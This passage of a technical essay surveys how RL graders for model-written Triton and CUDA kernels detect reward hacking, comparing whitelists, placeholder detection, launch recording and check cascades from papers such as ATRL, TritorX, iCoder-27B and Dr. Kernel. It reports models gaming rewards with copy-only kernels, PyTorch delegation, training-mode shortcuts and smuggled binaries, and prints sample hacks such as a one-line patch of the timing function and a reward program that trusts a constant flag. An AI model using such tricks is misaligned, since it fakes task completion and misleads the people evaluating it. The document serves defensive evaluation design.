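| Genuine, kernel behind the variable `fused` | reject (wrong) | reject (wrong) | reject (wrong) | reject (wrong) |

For training, requiring a launch looks like the best of the three changes. The genuine programs it rejects are easy to rewrite in the usual form, and the prompt can specify that form. Starting from `forward` is riskier unless the checker also tracks what `__init__` stores. Without that tracking, the checker penalizes the normal way of building a network in PyTorch, and KernelBench's third level consists of whole networks.

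None of the rules rejects D, partly because D looks like good code. *Trident* (2026) describes how the Python code around a kernel may choose between several variants based on the input before launching one. Like D, such a program contains launches that never run on the test inputs, so a checker that required every kernel to run would reject it. The simplest way to deal with D is to run the program and record whether any kernel starts, and *iCoder-27B* (2026) requires such evidence for the reward.

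A static check could reject D by requiring a launch on every path through `forward`, because the path to D's last line contains no launch. The checker wouldn't need to know which path the program takes. However, the rule would also reject genuine programs that fall back on PyTorch for unusual inputs, such as an empty batch. A model could also pass the check without doing any more of the task by adding a launch of `copy_kernel` to the PyTorch branch, which would make the program do what E does.

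## How does a checker tell whether the kernel does the work?

Submission E launches a kernel on every input, but PyTorch does all the arithmetic. A checker can reject it by limiting what the program does outside the kernel or by examining what the kernel does with its data. ATRL, Huawei's method for training models to write Triton kernels for its Ascend accelerators, does both. The paper that introduced it, *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation*, describes the static check in unusual detail.

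Under ATRL, the model works as an agent that writes a kernel, calls a verifier, reads the report and revises its code. The verifier runs the static check first, before compilation, the output test and timing, so a program that fails the static check never reaches the accelerator.

### Four grounds for rejection

The check parses the submission and rejects it in any of these cases:

- **No kernel.** The file contains no Triton kernel, or its kernels have empty bodies.
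- **Kernel not invoked.** No chain of calls leads from `forward` to the kernel. The check follows calls through helper functions in the same file.
- **PyTorch computes.** The program invokes a kernel but leaves part of the computation to PyTorch. `forward` may call only the kernel and a short list of permitted utilities. The check also looks for heavy PyTorch functions in the helpers that `forward` calls and in code at the top level of the file.
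- **Only placeholders.** Every kernel that the program launches merely loads values and stores them again.

The first two cases resemble the existence and reachability tests of the previous sections, with small additions. For example, ATRL's check would reject a decorated function whose body is only `pass`, which `find_kernels` would accept. The prompt is stricter than the description of the check because it requires `forward` to launch every kernel in the file. Read literally, this rules out decorated helper functions that only other kernels use.

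When the checker rejects code, it gives the reason and suggests a repair. *Kernel Verifier Skill* includes an example of such a report. It is a set of instructions from AscendOpGenAgent, the project that ATRL's paper links for one of its benchmarks. The report names the type of failure and lists each offending call with its line number, such as `F.softmax` on line 45. The static check that produces the report takes milliseconds and needs no accelerator. It covers the first three cases but has no rule for placeholder kernels.

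### What `forward` may do

A whitelist names what a program may do and forbids everything else. ATRL's prompt gives the model this one for `forward`:

| Purpose | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Allocate memory | `torch.empty`, `empty_like`, `zeros`, `ones`, `full` |
| Read metadata | `.shape`, `.size()`, `.stride()`, `.numel()`, `.dtype`, `.device` |
| Reshape, convert or copy | `.contiguous()`, `.to()`, `.view()`, `.reshape()`, `.permute()`, `.transpose()`, `.expand()`, `.clone()` |
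| Calculate the grid | `triton.cdiv` (division, rounded up), `triton.next_power_of_2` |

All numerical work belongs in the kernel. The prompt also forbids Python `for` and `while` loops in `forward`, presumably to stop the program from computing the result step by step outside the kernel.

A whitelist is much shorter than a list of banned operators would have to be. Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues (2025, *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs*) started from 629 operators in PyTorch's own test suite when they built TritorX, which writes Triton kernels for Meta's MTIA accelerator. Many operators also have several names. A program can apply relu with `torch.relu(x)`, `F.relu(x)`, `x.relu()` or a layer made with `nn.ReLU()`. A ban has to cover all of these, but a whitelist blocks them simply by leaving them out.

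A strict whitelist also rejects calls such as `self.act(x)`, so the checker doesn't need to trace what `self.act` is. But if `self.act` is a layer that launches a real Triton kernel, the whitelist rejects legitimate code unless the checker traces the call.

### Computation that doesn't look like a call

Submission F contains the line `z = x @ self.W`, and the right-hand side has this tree:

```
BinOp(
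  left=Name(id='x'),
  op=MatMult(),
  right=Attribute(value=Name(id='self'), attr='W'))
```

F's matrix product has no `Call` node, so a checker that compares only calls with its whitelist would miss it. ATRL's prompt bans all numerical work in `forward`, which includes this line, but a checker must also look at operators to enforce the ban.

`@` is easy to handle because a wrapper would use it only to multiply matrices. `+` and `*` are harder because a wrapper may also need them to calculate sizes. For example, `rows * cols` may give the number of elements the kernel should process, but it has the same kind of syntax tree as `x * scale`, which multiplies a whole matrix. Python doesn't require type declarations, so the checker has to work out which variables hold arrays. It could start with the arguments of `forward` and the parameters of the class, then treat anything calculated from them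 as an array, except metadata such as `x.shape[0]`.

A whitelist of `torch` functions can also miss method calls. TritorX's linter has its own whitelist, which permits `torch` functions only for allocating and reshaping arrays. Hammond and colleagues print a generated program for binary cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error. Its kernel calculates the error for each element, but the Python wrapper then returns `output.mean()`, so PyTorch calculates the average. A list of permitted `torch` functions doesn't apply to this call because it starts from the variable `output`. ATRL's prompt explicitly forbids `mean` and `sum`.

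ATRL's check also blocks several indirect ways to call library operators or do part of the arithmetic before the kernel launch. Hammond and colleagues forbid functions that run strings as code and don't let a wrapper move data to the CPU, where ordinary PyTorch could process it.

### The six submissions under ATRL's rules

The table shows the result of applying each rule separately to the submissions from the first section, assuming that the whitelist covers operators such as `@` as well as calls.

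| Submission | No kernel | Kernel not invoked | PyTorch computes | Only placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one kernel does everything | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| B: PyTorch only | reject | – | reject | – |
| C: kernel never used | pass | reject | reject | – |
| D: launch in a branch that never runs | pass | pass | reject | pass |
| E: kernel copies PyTorch's result | pass | pass | reject | reject |
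| F: PyTorch does the matrix product | pass | pass | reject | pass |

D passed every reachability rule in the previous section, but a whitelist rejects it because its last line computes the layer in PyTorch, which `forward` may not do in any branch. The whitelist would also reject a genuine program that falls back to PyTorch for unusual inputs, but the model can write a kernel for those inputs instead.

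The whitelist alone would reject B to F. The other rules are still useful for feedback, because "the kernel is never invoked" is a better hint for repairing C than an error about `torch.relu`.

### Recognizing a kernel that only copies

ATRL has an exact definition of a placeholder. A kernel is one if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It calls no computational function from `tl`, Triton's language module.
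2. Every value it stores is a variable whose only assignment is a `tl.load`.

A checker can test both conditions on the tree:

```python
MOVES = {"tl.program_id", "tl.arange", "tl.load", "tl.store"}

def is_placeholder(kernel):
    calls, assigned = [], {}
    for node in ast.walk(kernel):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Call):
            calls.append((ast.unparse(node.func), node.args))
        elif isinstance(node, (ast.Assign, ast.AugAssign)):
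            target = getattr(node, "target", None) or node.targets[0]
            value = ast.unparse(node.value)
            assigned.setdefault(ast.unparse(target), []).append(value)
    if any(f.startswith("tl.") and f not in MOVES for f, _ in calls):
        return False
    stored = [ast.unparse(args[1]) for f, args in calls if f == "tl.store"]
    return all(len(assigned.get(v, [])) == 1
               and assigned[v][0].startswith("tl.load(") for v in stored)
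```

`MOVES` holds functions that only locate or move data, and a real checker would need a longer list. The loop collects every call in the kernel and every value the kernel assigns to each variable. If the kernel calls any `tl` function outside `MOVES`, such as `tl.dot` or `tl.maximum`, it isn't a placeholder. Otherwise, the function checks where the value to be stored, the second argument of each `tl.store`, came from.

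In `copy_kernel`, the stored value is `v`, and its only assignment is `v = tl.load(src + i, mask=i < n)`, so the function returns `True`. The kernel does arithmetic to calculate the positions `i`, but the rule concerns only the values that the kernel stores. If the kernel also had the line `v = v * scale`, `v` would have two assignments and the function would return `False`.

The definition works well for E, but it can be wrong in both directions:

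| What the kernel does | Verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Stores `v` exactly as loaded, at the same position | placeholder | yes |
| Stores `tl.maximum(v + b, 0)` | not a placeholder | yes |
| Stores `v + 0` | not a placeholder | no |
| Moves each value to a new position, to reorder an array | placeholder | no |

The `v + 0` case is close to the no-op kernel that Tehrani and colleagues found in training. The syntax tree contains an addition, and a rule about the form of the code doesn't check whether the addition changes anything.

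The error in the last row can reject legitimate kernels. TritorX had to write a kernel for `channel_shuffle`, an operator that rearranges the channels of an array without changing any number. The version that Hammond and colleagues print loads a value from one position and stores it at another, and it computes only the positions. By ATRL's definition this is a placeholder, so a submission that launches no other kernel would fail. Such tasks aren't rare in a complete library. Hammond and colleagues class 75 of their operators as shape manipulation, though some of those may involve more than moving data.

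Exempting such tasks from the placeholder rule wouldn't solve this, because the whitelist permits `.view()`, `.transpose()` and `.contiguous()`, which together can perform the whole channel shuffle in PyTorch. A program could then launch `copy_kernel` on the result, which is the same hack as E. The placeholder rule rejects both this hack and a kernel that does the shuffle itself, and without the rule the checker accepts both. To separate them, the checker would have to forbid the reshaping calls on tasks where the kernel is supposed to do the reshaping. ATRL already labels some tasks as non-computational, because their outputs must match the reference bit for bit, so its designers could attach different static rules to that label.

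### The price of a whitelist

The whitelist rejects F, although KernelBench's rules allow it. To satisfy ATRL's check, the model must also write its own matrix product, which will probably be slower because the vendor's version is hard to match. Training with this rule therefore teaches a model to write complete kernels, even when an engineer would have kept the library call.

These restrictions are a bigger problem for whole networks. A network that applies the same layer twelve times would normally use a loop, but ATRL's prompt forbids loops in `forward`. Each convolution and matrix product also needs a new kernel.

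TritorX acknowledges a similar drawback. It describes as preferable a rule that lets a wrapper call other operators if the new accelerator already has kernels for them and no operator ends up depending on itself. This could be more efficient and might produce faster code, but the system would have to track every operator written so far and could no longer generate them all independently. The paper's strict rule is easier to justify than a similar rule on an ordinary GPU. TritorX exists to supply operators that the accelerator lacks, so a wrapper that calls another PyTorch operator may be calling one the accelerator doesn't have.

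The harm from a wrong rejection also depends on whether the model can try again. In TritorX, the linter's report goes back to the model, which gets up to 15 calls per attempt. In one example from the paper, the model used `tl.log1p`, which the linter didn't permit, and after the error message it wrote the same formula with `tl.log`. Hammond and colleagues compared single runs with and without the linter, using two models. Without it, the share of operators that passed all their tests fell from 55.3% to 48.9% with one model and from 72.0% to 68.7% with the other. This suggests that a strict check need not reduce the number of working kernels if the model can read the error message and try again. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ban on PyTorch operators, since the linter also catches Triton functions that the accelerator doesn't support.

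*CodeChecker* takes a middle course with two lists of PyTorch operators. It rejects any operator on the "hard" list that occurs in `forward`, but rejects those on the "soft" list only if the program launches no kernel. The soft list includes layer normalization, batch normalization, pooling and cumulative sums, because some existing Ascend programs use them to prepare data for a kernel. Users can move operators between the lists by editing a configuration file.

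This accepts more legitimate programs, but it can also let E through again. If the task is layer normalization, a program could call PyTorch's `layer_norm`, launch `copy_kernel` on the result and pass, because a kernel launch makes the soft operator acceptable and *CodeChecker* has no rule against placeholders. A single pair of lists can't be right for every task, because an operator that is harmless preparation in one task can be the whole computation in another.

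### How iCoder-27B's designers narrowed their ban

The team behind iCoder-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that writes GPU kernels and hardware designs, found during training that one rule didn't suit all tasks. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* that people set the project's goals and boundaries, and an AI agent ran the experiments and revised the reward.

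The first pilot for kernels rewarded a program if its output was correct and it contained a Triton kernel. The model learned to meet both conditions without writing a kernel that did the computation. Some answers did the computation in PyTorch behind a nominal Triton wrapper. Others launched a kernel that only copied loaded values to the output, as E does.

The agent then had to choose between reducing the reward for such answers and removing it. Yang and colleagues argue that a reduced reward would still push the model towards the exploit, which under GRPO happens whenever the other answers in the group earn even less. The agent therefore introduced three gates, conditions that a program had to meet before it could earn any reward for correctness or speed:

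- a kernel must have run, according to evidence collected during execution
- the kernel must not simply store the values it loaded
- the program must not delegate the computation to PyTorch

At first these gates applied to every task, and the ban on delegation rejected valid KernelBench solutions that were faster than the reference. The training data mixed tasks that required all computation to happen in generated Triton code with KernelBench tasks, which allowed a model to replace part of a program and keep the rest. A PyTorch call that was allowed in KernelBench could therefore break the rules of the other tasks.

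The final version kept the ban on delegation only for tasks whose definitions prohibit it. Yang and colleagues describe two sets of rules, which they call contracts. If the task is to implement an operator, the program may not leave that operator to PyTorch. If the task is to replace a model such as KernelBench's `Model`, the program may keep PyTorch operators outside the replaced part, and the verifier measures whether the new version is faster. F is acceptable only under the second contract.

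The gate against copying matters much more when a task permits delegation. E and F both call PyTorch and launch a kernel, and the main difference in their trees is that `bias_relu` changes the values it loads and `copy_kernel` doesn't. If E's kernel stored `z + 0`, a rule that rejects only unchanged values would accept it as a partial replacement.

Yang and colleagues don't report how many answers exploited the pilot or how many valid solutions the uniform ban rejected. Their account is still good evidence that both errors occur in real training and that fixing the first can cause the second.

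The choice of rule also changes what a benchmark score measures. ATRL's trained model solved 10 of the 50 whole-network tasks (20%) in KernelBench's third level, none of them faster than PyTorch. iCoder-27B solved 34% of the same tasks, and 10% of its answers were both correct and more than 1.05 times as fast as the reference. A correct answer under ATRL's rules must compute the entire network in new kernels, whereas iCoder-27B could leave most of the network to PyTorch. The whitelist may explain only part of the gap, or none of it, because the two systems also used different base models, accelerators and numerical tolerances.

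### Defining the intended implementation

Someone has to define the intended implementation for each task before a checker can look for it in a tree. For y = relu(xW + b), the definition could require new code for the whole expression, for at least the matrix product, or for any part of the expression. F meets only the last requirement. Baronio and colleagues objected when their model left the convolution to PyTorch, so requiring new code for the most compute-intensive operator in each task would suit their purpose better than banning all PyTorch operators.

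For tasks that allow partial replacement, a checker could take part of the definition from the reference program. The tree of our reference contains a matrix product, an addition and a relu. The checker could require a submission to remove at least one of these operators from the PyTorch code in `forward`. C, D and E would fail because they keep all three, while F would pass because it keeps only the matrix product. The checker would also need to account for PyTorch functions that combine several operators. For example, `torch.addmm` does a matrix product and an addition in one call, so a submission that used it would appear to have replaced both operators without any new kernel code for them.

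## How is the check done for CUDA and for code other than kernels?

The checks described so far depend on the kernel being Python code, as it is in Triton, but a CUDA submission usually carries its kernel as C++ in a string. Here is submission A rewritten in CUDA, with some details left out:

```python
cuda_src = r"""
__global__ void linear_relu_kernel(const float* x, ...) { ... }

torch::Tensor linear_relu(torch::Tensor x, torch::Tensor W, torch::Tensor b) {
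    auto y = torch::empty({x.size(0), W.size(1)}, x.options());
    linear_relu_kernel<<<grid, block>>>(x.data_ptr<float>(), ...);
    return y;
}
"""
ext = load_inline(name="ext", cpp_sources=..., cuda_sources=cuda_src,
                  functions=["linear_relu"])

class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    ...
    def forward(self, x):
        return ext.linear_relu(x, self.W, self.b)
```

The keyword `__global__` marks `linear_relu_kernel` as a kernel. `linear_relu` is a host function, which runs on the CPU and launches the kernel with triple angle brackets. `load_inline` compiles both and, according to PyTorch's *cpp extension* documentation, imports the result as a Python module by default. Python then calls only the host function. The company Sakana AI published a matrix kernel arranged the same way.

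In the Python tree, the whole C++ program is a single constant:

```
Assign(
  targets=[Name(id='cuda_src')],
  value=Constant(value='\n__global__ void linear_relu_kernel(...'))
```

The Python tree can still show that `forward` calls `ext.linear_relu`, but not what that function does. Suppose the model replaces the host function with this one:

```cpp
torch::Tensor linear_relu(torch::Tensor x, torch::Tensor W, torch::Tensor b) {
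    return torch::relu(torch::matmul(x, W) + b);
}
```

This is submission B rewritten in C++, where PyTorch's operators are also available. Only the text of the constant changes in the Python tree. A checker that counts any function registered through `load_inline` as a kernel, as Tehrani and colleagues describe, will accept this program. A whitelist for `forward` will also accept it unless the checker applies a similar list to the host function, permitting `torch::empty` and forbidding `torch::relu`.

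### Searching, parsing or compiling the C++

The simplest check takes the CUDA source string out of the Python syntax tree and searches it for `__global__`. This brings back the problems of text matching, because the string still contains the C++ comments. The search also finds kernels between `#if 0` and `#endif`, which the compiler discards.

Finding the kernel's name and its launch is harder. A pattern that takes the word after `__global__ void` as the name fails on `__global__ void __launch_bounds__(256) linear_relu_kernel(...)`, where `__launch_bounds__(256)` is a common way to limit the number of threads. Templates, which let one piece of C++ serve several number types, change the launch to `linear_relu_kernel<float><<<grid, block>>>(...)`, so the name is no longer next to the triple brackets. An early version of PyTorch's script for finding launches, *check kernel launches*, looks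 for `>>>` followed by arguments and a semicolon. According to its comments, a triply nested template can break it, presumably because a type such as `A<B<C<int>>>` also ends in three brackets.

A C++ parser avoids these mistakes if it supports CUDA's extra syntax and expands macros, which are abbreviations that C++ replaces with other code before parsing. PyTorch extensions often put the launch inside the macro `AT_DISPATCH_FLOATING_TYPES`, so the parser needs PyTorch's header files to expand it. *KernelArmor* (2026), a system for verifying that CUDA programs use memory and threads safely, has its own parser. It first scans for unsupported constructs, then rewrites CUDA's syntax for a general verification tool. Anyone building a reward checker this way would have to decide whether a program the checker can't parse should earn zero.

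The compiler can do the parsing instead. *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (2026) translates CUDA programs into MLIR, an intermediate form used by compilers, in which a launch is an explicit operation. Its tool reads the kernel's name, grid and arguments from that operation, so it doesn't have to interpret CUDA's launch brackets. *Checking Memory Safety of CUDA Kernels* (Eleutheriou, 2024) analyzes PTX, the assembly-like code that CUDA's compiler produces. PTX marks every kernel with `.entry`, and the compiler has already expanded the macros and generated a separate kernel for each number type the program uses.

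The table shows what each method would find.

| What the string contains | Search for `__global__` | C++ parser that expands macros | Compiled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| `__global__` only in a comment | kernel (wrong) | none | none |
| A kernel between `#if 0` and `#endif` | kernel (wrong) | none | none |
| A kernel declared through a macro for `__global__ void` | the word, but not the name | kernel | kernel |
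| A template kernel that nothing uses | kernel | kernel | none |
| Only a call to Thrust, an NVIDIA library of C++ templates | none | none, if it ignores library headers | kernel (wrong) |

In the last row, the compiler generates Thrust's kernels as part of the submission's own module, so counting kernels there would credit the model with the library's work. Inspecting the compiled code adds little work when the grader has to compile the submission anyway, but it can't save the compilation time. For training, I would remove the comments, search for a kernel and a launch, restrict the `torch::` calls, and leave the rest to run-time checks.

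Compiling a program and comparing its output with PyTorch's doesn't replace these checks, because those two steps alone would accept the host function that calls `torch::relu`. *Kernel Forge* (2026), a system that searches for faster CUDA kernels, does both with each candidate. A language model could read the C++ instead of a syntax-tree check, and *MusaCoder* (2026) includes training data for reviewing CUDA kernels against a PyTorch reference.

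### A gate for CUDA submissions

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* compares ways for an agent to remember its earlier attempts at a task. On KernelBench, the agent revises its CUDA code 50 times per task, so it has many chances to find a hack. Before compilation, a gate built on Python's `ast` module checks each attempt against five rules. An attempt that breaks any rule can't count as the agent's best for that task.

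The paper doesn't explain how the gate reads the C++ inside the string. The table shows where a checker would have to look to enforce each rule.

| The gate rejects a program that | In the Python tree | In the C++ string |
|---|---|---|
| has no explicit CUDA source with a `__global__` kernel | only the location of the string | the kernel |
| delegates all the reference's operations | `torch.relu`, `torch.compile` | `torch::relu`, calls to cuBLAS |
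| patches timing functions, the reference or evaluation code | assignments to imported modules | rarely relevant |
| modifies its inputs in place | `x.add_(1)`, `x[0] = 0` | a kernel that writes to an input's memory |
| starts background threads or processes, or puts timed work on an unsynchronized stream | `threading.Thread`, `torch.cuda.Stream` | `std::thread`, `cudaStreamCreate` |

The rule against patching suits a Python tree best. A submission could make itself look fast with one line:

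```python
torch.cuda.Event.elapsed_time = lambda *args: 0.001
```

The tree shows an assignment to an attribute. Ordinary programs also assign to attributes, as in `self.W = ...`, so the checker has to look at the first name in the target. Here that name is `torch`, an imported module that a submission has no good reason to change. The checker also needs a rule for `setattr(torch.cuda.Event, "elapsed_time", ...)`, which does the same thing through a call.

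The delegation rule is less strict than ATRL's whitelist because it rejects only programs that delegate everything. It therefore passes a CUDA version of F but should reject a CUDA version of E. The agent's prompt also includes a statement that dummy kernels and copies don't count, but the paper doesn't treat prompt instructions as enforcement.

Some hacks can't be recognized from the source code. For example, a program can return the reference's old output from reused memory just by calling `torch::empty`. Legitimate programs make the same call, so the harness instead keeps the reference output in memory until the comparison is over. The team also excluded three KernelBench tasks whose outputs are zero or nearly zero, since a kernel that writes only zeros could pass them.

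### Library calls and low-level primitives

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, face a similar problem on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Their benchmark has 53 operators, for which an agent writes kernels using CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. They list five kinds of hack and a defence against each:

| What a submission might do | Defence |
|---|---|
| Pass the operation to PyTorch, an operator library or CANN's own version | The rules forbid it, and run-time checks must trace the measured work to the submitted kernel |
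| Move the data to the CPU and compute there | The data must stay on the accelerator, and the evaluator must observe the kernel running |
| Store outputs or memorize the test cases | Hidden test cases and a separate process for each case |
| Return an object that postpones the computation | The evaluator accepts only real tensors with the expected structure |
| Tamper with the timer or profiler | The evaluator protects its measurement functions and rejects runs it can't trust |

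Gao and colleagues let a kernel use low-level primitives, since it can't do anything without them, but forbid calls to ready-made operators that would replace the kernel. For example, a softmax kernel may use a built-in instruction for exponentials, but the submission may not call Ascend's own softmax operator.

In Triton, a checker can often make this distinction by where a call appears, since `tl.dot` inside a decorated function is a building block and `torch.matmul` in `forward` is delegation. In C++, it would first have to separate the kernel from the host function, because both are in the same source. Gao and colleagues rely mainly on run-time enforcement instead. They give no credit for speed, which makes up half of their score, unless they can attribute the run to the submitted kernel. On dedicated machines, they can also prevent the program from silently using CANN's preinstalled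 version of the same operator.

A submission may also load a precompiled binary. There is no source to parse, so Gao and colleagues leave such cases to manual review.

### Checking a generated reward function

Static checks can also examine the code that calculates a reward. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates training tasks for agents that operate a computer. For each task, one AI agent sets up an initial state and a finished state, and another writes a Python program, `reward.py`, that scores the result. The program must return 0 on the initial state and 1 on the finished state.

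A bad reward program can meet both conditions. Suppose the task is to export a report with a sales chart:

```python
def reward():
    if not os.path.exists("report.pdf"):
        return 0.0
    chart_verified = True      # the report contains a chart
    return 1.0 if chart_verified else 0.5
```

The initial state has no report and the finished one does, so the function returns the right values. But an agent trained on this task could earn the full reward by creating an empty file called `report.pdf`. Wang and colleagues therefore scan each reward program for six forbidden patterns, using both regular expressions and Python's syntax tree:

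| Forbidden pattern | How a checker could find it |
|---|---|
| Setting a verification flag to a constant, as above | an assignment with a constant on the right |
| Adding such a flag to the score with no check in between | the order of statements |
| Returning 0.5 or 1.0 without inspecting the environment | a constant return value with no inspection before it |
| Giving points only because a file exists | an `if` statement whose only test is `os.path.exists` |
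| Running other programs through `subprocess` | an import or call |
| Replacing a check with a comment such as `# assume X is correct` | the raw text, because the tree omits comments |

These patterns have to be judged in context, because a good program may also contain `chart_verified = True` inside an `if` statement that has just found the chart. A model could also avoid the literal constant by writing `chart_verified = (1 == 1)`, which a simple rule about constants would miss.

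If the scan finds a pattern, the agent that wrote the program gets the match as feedback and tries again. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that loose checks can still get through. Of roughly 36,500 tasks that had passed both the scan and the tests on the two states, a panel of language models later rejected about 3,100, which gives some idea of what the earlier tests miss. The reasons included setup errors and unclear instructions as well as defective rewards, so the number doesn't measure the scan's error rate.

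### Software without a kernel to look for

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, test coding agents on much larger jobs, such as writing a Lua interpreter and updating it through several versions of the language. Their benchmark has 69 tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps. Most of its guards against hacking run the agent's program, but several are static:

- The verifiers scan the agent's files for foreign executables and copied upstream code, the existing implementation that the agent is supposed to reproduce.
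- For PHP and Ruby, they compare the structure of the agent's code with the upstream code.
- When a task requires a particular language or the removal of an old programming interface, source checks such as linters enforce it.

The structural comparison detects copies with renamed variables. For example, `total = price * count` and `a = b * c` have the same sequence of tokens if the checker ignores the names.

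The scan for copied code now also checks inside compressed files, a change made after an attack on an early version of the benchmark. The task was to write a compiler for Protocol Buffers, a data format, and the submission contained the official compiler in a compressed file. A small C program unpacked it during the build and ran it, and the step passed.

To catch shortcuts that pass the checks without doing the work, Zeng and colleagues mostly inspect the running program. In one task, the agent must move a web application to a newer version of the Rails framework and remove outdated calls. An early verifier accepted a submission that only changed a configuration file to turn off warnings about those calls. The new verifier captures the warnings inside the running application, where that setting has no effect. The migration checks also read the Rails version from the running application,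 because a file that lists the required version doesn't prove the application works with it.

Kernels are easier to check because the language marks them, with `@triton.jit` in Triton and `__global__` in CUDA. A checker can reject any program without the relevant mark, even if the hack is new. Wang and colleagues have no comparable mark for a genuine verification step, so they list known bad patterns. A Lua interpreter has no such mark either, so Zeng and colleagues have to run it on test programs, including some that a correct interpreter must stop with an error.

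## How is it established that the kernel runs?

A static check doesn't run the program, so a submission can pass it and then crash, or skip its kernel as D does. "The kernel runs" can mean several things, and each item in this list depends on the ones above it:

1. The file parses, so Python can build a syntax tree from it.
2. The file imports. Python loads the libraries the file names, defines its classes and turns each function marked `@triton.jit` into a kernel object.
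3. The Triton compiler accepts the kernel. Triton compiles a kernel at its first launch, and again when a later launch passes arguments of a new type or different constants.
4. The launch finishes. The kernel doesn't loop forever or crash by accessing memory it may not use.
5. The output is right.

Building the tree establishes only the first item. A checker can look for some later problems in the tree but can't rule them all out.

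### Valid Python, invalid Triton

This kernel applies relu to an array. It is `copy_kernel` with one operation added and one annotation missing:

```python
@triton.jit
def relu_kernel(src, dst, n, size):
    i = tl.program_id(0) * size + tl.arange(0, size)
    v = tl.load(src + i, mask=i < n)
    tl.store(dst + i, tl.maximum(v, 0), mask=i < n)
```

The code is valid Python, `find_kernels` returns `relu_kernel`, and the file imports without an error. But the first launch ends in a compilation error, because Triton needs the block size when it compiles the kernel, and here `size` is an ordinary argument. Writing `size: tl.constexpr` fixes this for a size of 1024. A size of 1000 still fails, because `tl.arange` only accepts powers of two.

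A checker could find the missing annotation in the syntax tree, but not the bad size if the program calculates it from `x.shape`. Data types cause a similar problem because `tl.exp` accepts 32-bit floating-point numbers but not 16-bit ones, so the same softmax kernel may compile for one input and fail for another.

The table shows when different mistakes in a relu kernel come to light.

| Mistake | When it shows |
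|---|---|
| A missing closing bracket | Python parses the file |
| `import tritn` | Python imports the file |
| A block size of 1000 | Triton compiles the kernel |
| No masks, so the last block runs past the end of the array | The kernel runs, though it may also finish and silently overwrite other data |
| `tl.minimum` in place of `tl.maximum` | The grader compares the outputs |

Triton compiles a kernel when it is first launched, so it never compiles the `linear_relu` kernel in C or D. That kernel could contain the mistake above, and both submissions would still import, run and return the right output. With CUDA, however, `load_inline` compiles the whole C++ string, so a syntax error in an unused kernel stops the program.

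Checking the syntax tree can therefore rule out a file that has no kernel, but it can't establish that a kernel runs, because a file with a kernel and a launch may still fail at any later step.

### A cascade of tests

Training systems usually put their tests in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. ATRL's verifier, which *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* describes, has four stages:

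| Stage | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| Static analysis | Parses the source and applies the four rules against missing, unused, incomplete and placeholder kernels |
| Compilation | Imports and runs the submission in a separate process with a time limit |
| Correctness | Compares the outputs with the reference in every test case |
| Timing | Measures both programs on each input shape, with five runs to warm up and five that count |

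The compilation stage has to run the program, since Triton doesn't compile a kernel until its first launch. The verifier reports import errors and failed launches as compile errors too. The time limit stops a program that never finishes. The separate process contains crashes, which matters because an illegal memory access can leave a process unable to use the GPU again. KernelGYM, the test environment that *Dr. Kernel* introduces, also starts a new process for every evaluation. It runs only one task at a time on each GPU so that other programs don't disturb the timing.

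In the correctness stage, ATRL's verifier creates both programs with the same random seed so that their weights agree bit for bit. Before comparing outputs, it checks that weights and buffers with the same names match. If they didn't, the outputs would differ even if the kernel were correct, and the model would waste its turns trying to fix the wrong thing. For 32-bit numbers, every output ŷ must satisfy |ŷ − y| ≤ 0.001 + 2⁻¹³|y|, where y is the reference value. KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 is much looser, and ATRL's designers found that it let some incorrect kernels through. Timing starts only if every test case passes.

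The static check goes first because it is fast. Suppose it takes *s* seconds, the later stages take *c* seconds, and it rejects a share *p* of submissions. Running it first adds *s* seconds to every evaluation and saves *pc* seconds on average, so it shortens the average evaluation whenever *s* < *pc*. If the static check takes 10 milliseconds and the later stages take 30 seconds, it saves time when it rejects more than one submission in 3,000.

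The order also affects the feedback the model gets from the report. If C's unused kernel is the problem, the model should get that feedback before it uses turns on a numerical error elsewhere in the program. The order doesn't change which programs pass, because a submission must pass every stage.

Some tests of whether a kernel is used can't come first because they need a running program. *MusaCoder* describes a system for CUDA and for GPUs from the Chinese company Moore Threads that checks for library calls after testing correctness. The system compiles submissions on separate CPU machines so that GPUs don't sit idle during compilation.

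### Recording the launches

The most direct way to find out whether a kernel runs is to record each launch. In versions of Triton where every launch goes through a method called `run`, a grader can replace that method before it loads the submission:

```python
launched = []
original_run = triton.runtime.JITFunction.run

def recording_run(self, *args, **kwargs):
    launched.append(self.fn.__name__)
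    return original_run(self, *args, **kwargs)

triton.runtime.JITFunction.run = recording_run
```

After C or D has run, `launched` is empty because neither submission launched a kernel. The launch in D is in a branch that didn't execute, so the recorder can be used without analyzing whether the condition `x.dim() == 3` can be true. Running E adds `copy_kernel` to the list and running F adds `bias_relu`, so both pass.

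A grader should also compare the recorded names with the kernels in the submitted file. PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, generates Triton kernels (*DRTriton*), and the model shouldn't get credit for those.

KernelGYM has recorded launches in this general way since February 2026. Its designers had seen a layer normalization submission that defined a Triton kernel and never called it. The submission's `forward` also checked `self.training`, PyTorch's flag for training mode, and skipped the real computation when the flag was true. PyTorch modules start in training mode, so the submission looked fast.

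KernelGYM therefore runs each program in both training and evaluation mode. According to *Dr. Kernel*, it marks a program as incorrect if it "executes no Triton kernel in either mode". This could mean that a program must launch a kernel in at least one mode, or that it must do so in both. Only the stricter rule would reject a program that launches its kernel in evaluation mode but takes the shortcut in training mode.

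While the 14-billion-parameter Dr. Kernel model trained with this check, the share of hacks among its answers on KernelBench's second level fell from about 20% to about 3%. On the first level the share was 1.7%, against about 10% for AutoTriton. Neither comparison isolates the check's effect, because the first has no matching run without the check and the second is between models with different training data and sizes. In a better-controlled experiment, the designers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the check, changing nothing else. The share of correct answers that were faster than PyTorch stopped rising after about 50 training steps without the check but kept rising with it. The evaluation applied the check to both versions, so neither got credit for hacks of this kind.

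If these hack rates rely on counting launches, however, an answer like E looks genuine, so the true share of answers that leave the work to PyTorch could be higher than 3%.

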